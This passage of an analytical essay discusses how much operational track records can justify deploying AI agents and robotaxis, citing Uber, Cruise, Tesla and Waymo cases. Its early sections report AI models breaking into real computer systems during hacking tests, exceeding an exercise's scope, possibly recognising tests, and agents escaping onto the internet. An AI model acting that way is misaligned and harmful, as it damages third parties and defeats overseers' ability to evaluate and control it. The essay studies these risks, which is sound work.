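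A developer with complete logs can still miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models.

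Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the intrusions. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth intrusion, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed them, and the company found nothing else as severe.

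Four intrusions in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, while three in the original 141,000 is one in 47,000. Most of the 481 million transcripts record work in which the model had no comparable opportunity to intrude, so the second rate is more informative about hacking tests. Neither is the rate for ordinary customers. Claude reviewed the transcripts, which is also a weakness, because a model may fail to recognise a harmful action for the same reason that another version of it took that action.

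The rate can be far higher in other conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that test could be between about 10% and 36%. No one would have predicted a rate that high from hundreds of millions of transcripts of other kinds of work.

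### A new model every few months

METR (2026) published an evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) followed twelve weeks later. The software around a model changes even faster. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code improves daily.

Twelve weeks is plenty of time to detect common and obvious failures. At ten million tasks a day, a model would complete 840 million tasks before its successor arrived. If none did serious harm, and somebody would have noticed if they had, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would be about one in 280 million tasks. Harms that take longer to surface can be missed. If an agent writes a security hole into a program and nobody finds it for six months, the model will have a clean record the whole time it is in use, and users will already have moved on to a successor that may make the same mistake.

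Developers mostly rely on tests to argue that a new model is no worse than the old one. METR assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, working mainly from information that Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, along with earlier trends and a few tests of its own over ten business days. But a model that is better at research could be more or less safe as an office assistant.

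### Tasks and attackers that keep changing

A robotaxi company can list the streets where its cars may drive, but a general-purpose agent's operating conditions are very hard to specify because it accepts any request that someone can put into words. Its performance also varies greatly between tasks that look similar to an outsider. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of trained models.

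An agent's average rate of harm depends on which tasks people give it. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one short task per million and one long task per 10,000, and that long tasks increase from 0.3% to 3% of all tasks. Its overall rate of harm triples, from 1.3 to 4 per million, although the agent itself hasn't changed. The growth in eight-hour requests on Codex means this concern is not just hypothetical. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult tasks, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) warns that less oversight leaves agents more room to misread what a user wants.

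Attackers are another source of change. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, and anyone who can write to those can try to mislead the agents. Tate's suggestion of treating a vehicle's surroundings as an adversary was partly a metaphor, but it applies literally to agents. Unlike rain that interferes with a shuttle's sensors, an attacker can study the system, keep trying until an attack works, and then use it against every copy of the model, deliberately producing a common-cause failure.

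An agent's failure rate depends on how hard attackers try, which depends on what they could gain. They can gain little from an agent that only summarises documents, but much more once a million people have connected the same agent to their bank accounts. Its earlier clean record may reflect only a lack of interest from attackers. Defenders also learn, so the rate need not rise, but there is no reason to expect it to stay constant.

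### When a clean record reflects limited ability

A shuttle with a top speed of ten miles per hour will never have a high-speed crash, so the absence of such crashes is no evidence about how it would drive at sixty. Similarly, if a model isn't capable of some harmful act, its record can't show whether the model would commit the act if it could.

This matters for the claim developers most want to make, that their models will not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, the pursuit of aims nobody intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice in the company's newer models, partly because of experience with the older ones. This is close to the proven-in-use argument for industrial components. It has the same gap, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities and tendencies change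 suddenly as models grow.

Another limitation on that list is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, even a large number of good results may not carry over to real work. Operational data should help, since it comes from real work. But a model may not always distinguish real work from tests, and the four intrusions involved the opposite problem, in which models acted on real systems after being told that they were in a simulation.

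Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the public can't see also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

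The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

The argument that risk is low because models can't do much harm stops holding once they can, and further operation without incident doesn't change that. Developers therefore need to say in advance which models the argument covers. Anthropic has tried to do this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its low-risk assessment of two earlier models would also apply to future ones within a specified scope.

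It is getting harder to tell when models have left such a scope. In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

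With better tests of misalignment, trust in AI agents would depend less on their limited ability. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

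### Learning through gradual release

Some of what people need to know about an agent can't be learned before anyone uses it. Anthropic argues that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests of the model alone can't fully describe it. No laboratory test would have revealed that people turn off approvals as they gain experience. A gradual release lets a developer learn such things while relatively few people are exposed. (Some researchers argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents at all, in which case there is nothing to release.)

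Anthropic did something like this in 2026 with its most capable hacking models. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a chance to fix flaws before many other people had similar tools, a benefit that doesn't depend on the developer learning anything from the early users.

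How much a pilot reveals depends mostly on how common the harm is. Suppose the pilot covers 100,000 tasks. A fault that does damage once in 10,000 tasks will almost certainly appear, and the developer can fix it before the full release. A fault that does damage once in ten million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in the pilot. If the system handles ten million tasks a day after the full release, that fault would do damage about once a day.

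The confidence horizon is also short. Even if an assessor were 92% confident that an agent had no dangerous fault, a million clean tasks would justify only five million more, which is 12 hours of use at that rate. It is hard to see how anyone could justify 92% confidence for a general-purpose agent. Cotra thinks it is difficult to bound the risk from AI confidently even over a few months.

Gradual release is good at finding frequent harms that people notice quickly, such as deleted files, misunderstood instructions and the more obvious attacks. It often misses harms that take a long time to surface, such as an undiscovered security hole, and harms that require many agents to be running at once. It can't reveal what a model would do with abilities or access it doesn't yet have. And a developer can't learn from a one-time catastrophe in the usual way, by fixing the fault and trying again.

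A record that begins at public release can also start too late, because a cautious release does not prevent harm from the developer's internal use. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who campaign against building superhuman AI, recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet in May 2026 and began hacking other companies in July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale.

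Developers can stage permissions as well as the number of users. An agent might begin by reading files, then edit copies, and only later change live systems. Replit's agent couldn't have deleted Lemkin's database at either of the earlier stages. Staging works only if the developer can take a permission back, and it can't do that after publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Staging also assumes that the agent treats live systems with at least as much care as copies, and developers can't confirm that from the record of the earlier stages.

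## Why systems are deployed before there are grounds to trust them

Companies often put an autonomous system into public use before its record can show that it is safe. They may underestimate the risk, or they may understand it but expect other people to bear much of it. Or they may be right to deploy the system, because waiting would do more harm. These explanations call for different responses. Better information could correct an underestimate, but it wouldn't stop a company that already understands the risk and profits from taking it.

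### Following a robot that has just failed

Some of the best-known evidence that people rely on machines too readily comes from an experiment with a simulated fire. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which could enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. All 26 participants then followed the robot when it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, rather than leaving by the marked exit they had come in through.

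In smaller follow-up trials, an experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down. In others the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. R&D World reports that across all the trials, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit.

Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot perform badly. Even if 20% of people would refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it. Most of the participants were students, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* raises the possibility that they were being polite or didn't feel in danger. By contrast, *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) suggests that danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. In the same group's earlier virtual experiments, where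 nobody could get hurt, people did not follow a faulty robot.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports more mixed results from a later virtual experiment. When a robot led people towards an exit, 75% followed it, and 60% followed if it had already made a mistake. When a crowd was running the other way, 45% followed a robot with no earlier mistakes, but under 12% followed one that had made a mistake. People may therefore keep following an unreliable machine mainly when nobody offers them an alternative. When the robots only pointed the way, at most 27% followed.

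Nobody seems to have repeated the smoke experiment in 2025 or 2026, and related studies disagree. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026) found that participants reported less trust in robots that made errors. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a small 2025 experiment, found that participants reported more trust after a robot failed, which surprised the researchers. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Their confidence in the robot recovered once they saw it succeed again. But a few successes are weak evidence, since a robot that fails a third of the time will succeed twice in a row 44% of the time.

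People can also defer to a machine when they are trying hard to be right. UC Merced's *Study* describes a 2024 experiment with simulated drone strikes, in which the researchers urged participants not to kill innocent people by mistake. The participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time. After a robot gave them unreliable advice, their final choices were right about 50% of the time.

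These experiments don't directly explain why a company launches too early. The participants were users who had to decide quickly, whereas managers and regulators have engineers to consult and months to think. Overtrust probably matters more when a company relies on a person to catch the mistakes of a machine that isn't ready.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The shuttle attendant who stops watching after weeks without incident shows what researchers call automation complacency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews the research. Studies have found complacency in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes. People are less complacent during simple tasks, but they are worse at noticing failures when the machine seldom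 fails.

As a result, better software can make a supervised vehicle more dangerous. Suppose the town's shuttle makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and the attendant misses 5% of them, so one error goes uncorrected every 2,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, with an error every 1,000 miles. The attendant now has so little to do that they miss 60% of the errors, and one goes uncorrected about every 1,700 miles. These numbers are invented, and supervision needn't deteriorate that much. But a company that assumes the attendant will stay equally alert will overestimate how safe its tests are.

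### Who gains from going first

A company can also release a system too early without overestimating its safety. Suppose a company could release an AI agent now or in a year. Releasing it now raises the chance of a serious mishap from 5% to 10%, and a mishap would cost the company $1 billion. Waiting creates a 50% chance of losing $500 million of business to a rival. Releasing now therefore adds $50 million to the company's expected losses from a mishap but avoids an expected loss of $250 million to the rival, so the company releases the agent. If a mishap would also do $5 billion of harm to other people, and the company had to pay for that harm, releasing now would add $300 million to its expected losses from a mishap, and it would wait.

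Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for such harm. It works less well when nobody can trace the harm to its cause, or when the company can't afford to pay.

Competition also favours whichever company is most optimistic. If ten companies have equally unready systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding its system is ready, there is a 65% chance that at least one launches. The public would probably be exposed to an unready system even if the typical company had sound judgement.

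Governments compete too, because a strict state can lose jobs and investment to a lax one. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. According to the NTSB, Arizona required no application from companies that tested with an operator in the car, and in June 2019, 21 states still had no rules on testing. Competition doesn't always weaken the rules, though. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for one because it served as the state's stamp of approval.

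Finally, a company has to operate its system to build a track record, so the first company to launch also gets the first data. This is a legitimate reason to start operating, but it justifies a small trial much better than a large launch.

### RAND's argument against waiting

Waiting also does harm, since human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) models the effects of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covers 500 scenarios, which differ in when the cars arrive, how much they improve and how quickly people adopt them.

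Releasing autonomous vehicles early would save more lives than waiting, over 15 years in nearly all conditions and over the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* puts the benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

A much simpler calculation helps to explain these large numbers. If *D* people die on the roads each year, automated cars do a share *s* of the driving, and they are safer than people by a fraction *i*, then the number of lives they save each year is about

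D × s × i

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in a year. If we round that to 35,000, cars that are 10% safer and do 20% of the driving would save 700 lives a year, which is useful but only 2% of the total.

Most of the benefit of releasing self-driving cars early comes years after release. Suppose their share of driving grows by 2.5 percentage points a year after release, and their safety advantage over human drivers rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 20 years, whether or not they are released. Immediate release then saves about 308,000 lives over 30 years. Waiting until the cars are 90% safer saves only about 39,000, because they then have just ten years to replace human drivers. But if cars released immediately never became more than 10% safer, they too would save only about 39,000 lives. The argument for early release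 therefore depends heavily on the cars continuing to improve and on adoption being slow.

It also assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, which is very hard to establish in advance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company would need to drive about 51 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 10% lower death rate. In practice, a regulator would have to release cars that it believed, but had not shown, were slightly safer.

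That might still be reasonable if the regulator could reverse the decision. Suppose the cars were actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers. By the same formula, they would need to drive about 62 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this, which would take a fleet doing 2% of American driving about a year. There would be around 70 additional deaths over that distance. That is few compared with the possible benefit, but the estimate depends on the company reporting every death, the software staying the same, and the regulator being willing to withdraw a popular product.

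### Backlash, private testing and consent

Early crashes could frighten the public and delay adoption. This risk could justify a short wait before deployment more easily than a long one. If waiting two years removed a 30% chance of a ten-year setback, it would avoid an expected delay of three years, which is longer than the wait itself. A 20-year wait would be much harder to justify on these grounds, because few setbacks would last that long.

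Another objection is that cars might improve without much public exposure. Kalra and Groves found that waiting does little harm if cars can improve rapidly without wide deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible. In the simple calculation, if cars could go from 10% to 90% safer in two years of private work, waiting for them would lead to about 45,000 additional deaths over 30 years, rather than about 268,000.

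Waymo's experience suggests that wide deployment may be less necessary than Kalra and Groves expected. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and its driverless fleet has covered less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Waymo did need public roads, but its cars seem to have passed RAND's 75% level for injuries, though not necessarily for deaths, without the wide consumer release in RAND's model. A city can therefore reject both a mass release of barely better cars and a ban that lasts until they are nearly perfect.

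RAND's model counts deaths, so it doesn't address the objection that bystanders haven't consented to the risk. This objection seems fairly weak if a self-driving car is already less likely than a human driver to hit pedestrians, because pedestrians don't consent to human drivers either, including learners.

Consent matters much more if a self-driving car is still worse than a human driver and the benefits will go to other people years later. In medicine, future patients' interests don't entitle doctors to enrol someone in a risky trial without asking. A company can't ask everyone on a street, so a public authority has to decide for them. The authority should at least require strong safeguards during testing and compensation for anyone hurt.

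### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. To avoid false alarms, Uber had designed the system to hold back emergency braking and rely on the operator instead.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

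The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. That was enough to make an operator complacent but far too little to show that the car was safe. If the route was ten miles long, an average human driver would kill someone on it about once in 9 million trips.

Complacency explains why nobody was watching the road, but Uber's management had removed other protections. In autumn 2017 the company cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

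Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers had good reason to know that their main safeguard was unreliable. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber knew the software was unfinished, so the pressure to test more cars seems to explain its decisions better than overtrust does.

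RAND's argument doesn't justify these tests, because it concerns cars that are already safer than human drivers. Uber also didn't need public roads to test how its software handled people crossing away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely met such people, and the company trained the operators on a closed course with dummies that crossed the same way. Its engineers could have tested the software in that situation without putting anyone at risk. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British group, recreated it on a closed course with a standard Volvo, which either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber's revised software braked in time in a simulation.

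When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited the cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. It could have tested this cautiously from the start, though its cars would have driven fewer miles.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was competing with Waymo in San Francisco. In August 2023 a state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides at any time of day. On 2 October a vehicle hit a pedestrian, and a driverless Cruise car then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet.

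Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA. Products Liability Law Reporter says the company disclosed it in an updated report the following month and maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

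A company whose permission to operate depends on its record has a strong motive to hide the worst parts, particularly while a rival is expanding in the same city. That motive explains withholding information better than overtrust does. The official penalties were modest compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024), and its criminal fine was $500,000, as part of a three-year agreement to defer prosecution (Claims Journal, 2024).

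Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more damage. California revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, and the company suspended driverless operation across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Honest reporting might not have saved Cruise, because the crash was serious, but its false report made it harder for regulators to trust anything else the company told them.

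The case gives some support to the worry about backlash. GM Authority (2024) reports that Mark Reuss, the president of General Motors, said it would take years to regain public trust in the technology. Yet Waymo continued to expand in San Francisco and elsewhere, so the setback seems to have mainly affected Cruise. One case can't show how the public would react to several such crashes in a year.

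Cruise's false report is also a problem for RAND's argument. Releasing cars that may be slightly safer is much easier to defend if regulators can stop them when they turn out to be dangerous, and regulators need accurate crash reports to do that. NHTSA responded by requiring Cruise to report its mileage, its number of vehicles and whether they had drivers, and to summarize its software updates.

### Tesla's robotaxis

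Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor, and has since removed the monitors from some cars. This looks like staged deployment, so the evidence for each step matters.

Tesla said on an earnings call in July 2026 that its cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" lets Tesla decide which incidents count. Even if the cars had no injury crashes, human drivers would have had a 29% to 58% chance of matching that record over such a short distance. This estimate uses the IIHS and Waymo rates for human drivers in Austin, at which people would have between 0.5 and 1.2 injury crashes on average over the same distance.

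*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the unsupervised total had passed one million miles by 3 September. This growth would be acceptable to an assessor who was already 92% confident that the cars had no dangerous fault, because 380,000 clean miles would then support another 1.9 million. But outsiders have little basis for such high confidence.

In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this figure included supervised operation. If it did, safety monitors were partly responsible for the result.

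Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at about five miles per hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. The count doesn't give a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage.

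*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, claims that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. It also reports five interventions by remote operators. If that count is right, taking the monitor out of the car didn't remove all human help. The crash-rate claim is uncertain because there have been few crashes and Tesla's mileage figures are unclear.

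*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems was reportedly on. These crashes don't show how safe the robotaxis are, because assistance systems rely on a driver and can be on without causing a crash. The federal records of these crashes are also redacted.

Commercial pressure plausibly explains Tesla's pace, since the company is trying to catch up with Waymo and announces its mileage to investors. The public evidence doesn't show whether its managers also trust the cars too much. RAND's argument could support the expansion if the cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers, but Tesla hasn't released enough data for outsiders to check whether they are. It could publish its driverless mileage by city, as Waymo does, and stop redacting its crash reports.

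## Variables that decide whether a class can be deployed

Tesla could answer many of the doubts about its robotaxis by publishing more data. Some other systems would be unfit to deploy even if their owners published all their data, because no data that could be collected safely would include the failures that matter most. Whether a class of system has this problem depends on what could go wrong, where the systems operate and what people could do about a failure. An authority can investigate most of these factors before the first system runs.

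### How bad and how permanent the harm could be

A robotaxi fleet that kills one person a year does the same average harm as a system with a one in a million chance each year of killing a million people. After ten years the fleet will almost certainly have killed someone, while the other system has a 99.999% chance of a perfect record. That perfect record is nearly worthless as evidence, so the authority has to consider the worst possible harm separately from the average.

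Chemical plants show how hard it is to act on this. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow notes that hundreds of plants with the same potential for disaster have operated for decades, but only Bhopal has had one on that scale. But the US government found that American plants had 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly with a different wind or more people nearby. By the zero-failure bound, after 17 releases without a disaster, the chance that the next one becomes a disaster could still be as high as 16%. At that rate, the United States would have a disaster like Bhopal about every seven years.

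A terrible worst case isn't enough to rule out a class, since countries keep these plants because they want the products. We can imagine a terrible worst case for almost any system. For example, the town's shuttle might hit a fuel tanker outside the hospital. Asking what limits the harm is more useful. A shuttle's speed and the number of people nearby limit the harm it can do. Software that controls every power station in a country has no comparable limit unless engineers build one.

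It matters whether the deployment can be reversed, as well as whether the harm can. Suppose a grid company hands control to an AI agent, dismisses its control-room staff, and finds a serious fault five years later. The company can switch off the agent in a second, but nobody is left who knows how to run the grid. The deployment gradually became irreversible without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, the company could keep a crew who run the grid by hand one week a month, though this will look like a waste of money in every year without a fault.

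A small trial can reveal a serious failure that is a worse version of a common one, but not a failure that appears only at full scale. Nuclear reactors are a difficult case. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's work, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but fewer than 35 came from reactors the size of the one there. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would support only the claim that accidents happen less than once per 12 reactor-years.

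*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the hazards of an AI system before operation, because people discover new capabilities and risks only through testing that resembles deployment.

### Surroundings, attackers and time to step in

A stable environment makes an old record more useful, but a system can change its own environment. Even a dam can do this, though its setting seems about as stable as any machine's. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from Perrow's book, describes 6,000 minor earthquakes in the ten years after engineers dammed the Colorado River to create Lake Mead, in an area that previously had none. An AI agent that set electricity prices could likewise change when millions of people charge their cars, and its record from before they adapted would then be a poor guide to its later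 performance.

An adversary can also make a long clean record misleading. A hostile state that finds a way to deceive power grid software has good reason to save it for a war, so ten years of peacetime operation may include no such attack. The grid company can hire people to attack the software first. This is much better than waiting for a real attack, but a foreign intelligence service may have far more time and money than the hired attackers.

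A person's ability to intervene depends on how much time they have and whether they can get information from an independent source. In June 1980, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, twice sent warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Officers saw that neither the satellites nor the radar had detected any launches. The second time, they established in less than three minutes that the alarm was false, though bomber crews had already started their engines. A faulty 46-cent chip had changed a zero to a two in the missile count of NORAD's routine test message, which had the same format as a real warning.

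A launch system that relied on those messages alone could have fired at a country that hadn't attacked. Engineers could program it to check the radar and satellites as well, but they would have to think of every necessary check in advance, whereas an officer can hesitate for a reason nobody anticipated.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests rose so sharply that staff fell behind, and some cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

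ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages lasting at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco adds that just over 800 Waymos entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

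This was a common-cause failure. If each of 800 cars independently had a 1% chance of getting stuck on a given evening, about eight would get stuck, and the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in 100 million. Such estimates don't apply during a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once.

The cars also depended on the same remote assistants. Waymo has about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them were available to San Francisco, each request took one minute, and each car drove for five minutes between requests, 400 cars would hardly have to wait. With 800 cars, the assistants could answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer about once every 11 minutes and spend about five of those minutes waiting and blocking the street.

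Waymo says its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Those outages were in effect small trials, but they didn't reveal the problem. More than 100 million driverless miles didn't reveal it either, because the queue for remote staff depends on how many cars need help at once. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for software and staff that treat each car separately.

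Human drivers don't all stop because one office is busy, although people also drove badly in the blackout and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. That should shorten the queue. But the company introduced the checks out of caution, and an error in the new rule would affect every car that received it.

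Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could cut power and phone networks and damage roads while many more people needed ambulances. A robotaxi company can't wait for a record of major earthquakes, but it can rehearse for one by disconnecting part of its fleet at night and timing how long its staff take to clear the cars from the streets. At a hearing, Waymo wouldn't disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, which outsiders would need to judge its capacity.

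An outage on 31 March 2026 affected at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, and police attributed it to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours and that Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide a few weeks later. Restricting every company because of one company's failure makes sense only if the others share the weakness. Dependence on remote staff or a central service is a plausible shared weakness, and a regulator can check for it much faster than it can collect crash statistics.

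### Alternatives and the people at risk

The alternatives to a system can matter as much as its failure rate. Suppose an AI system that diagnoses patients makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 200. A village two days' travel from a doctor might reasonably accept it, even though a city with good clinics might reasonably refuse it.

Deploying a diagnostic system in a village that otherwise has no access to diagnosis is a hard case because the people with the worst alternatives would also bear the most risk. A company could improve its system by testing it on villagers and then sell it to city hospitals. The villagers could still be better off with the system than with no diagnosis, but they would have a good claim to compensation, the improved version, and the right to stop using the system.

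Perrow separates risks that people accept, such as skiing, from risks that companies impose on them for profit. He also distinguishes four groups of possible victims: operators, passengers, bystanders and future generations. Operators can demand training or resign, but future generations can't object. The distribution of deaths matters too. A calculation that counts only deaths treats fifty deaths on a state's roads over a holiday weekend as equal to fifty in a town of a hundred, even though the second would destroy a community.

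### The argument from unobtainable evidence

These variables combine into an argument that some classes should stay out of use however good their current record is:

1. An authority should deploy a system only if it has justified confidence that the system is safe enough.
2. For some classes, the operational data needed for that confidence could come only from operation that risks the very harm in question.
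3. No other evidence is sufficient for these classes.
4. So nobody should deploy them.

The first premise is too strong. If the existing arrangement is deadly, requiring confidence that its replacement is safe can prolong the danger. A better premise would require justified confidence that deployment is better than the alternatives. This standard is still hard to meet when the worst possible harm is enormous. Suppose a system saves 100 lives a year but might kill ten million people at once. It does more good than harm on average only if the chance of that disaster is below one in 100,000 per year. Showing this with 95% confidence from operational data alone would take about 300,000 years of operation without such a disaster.

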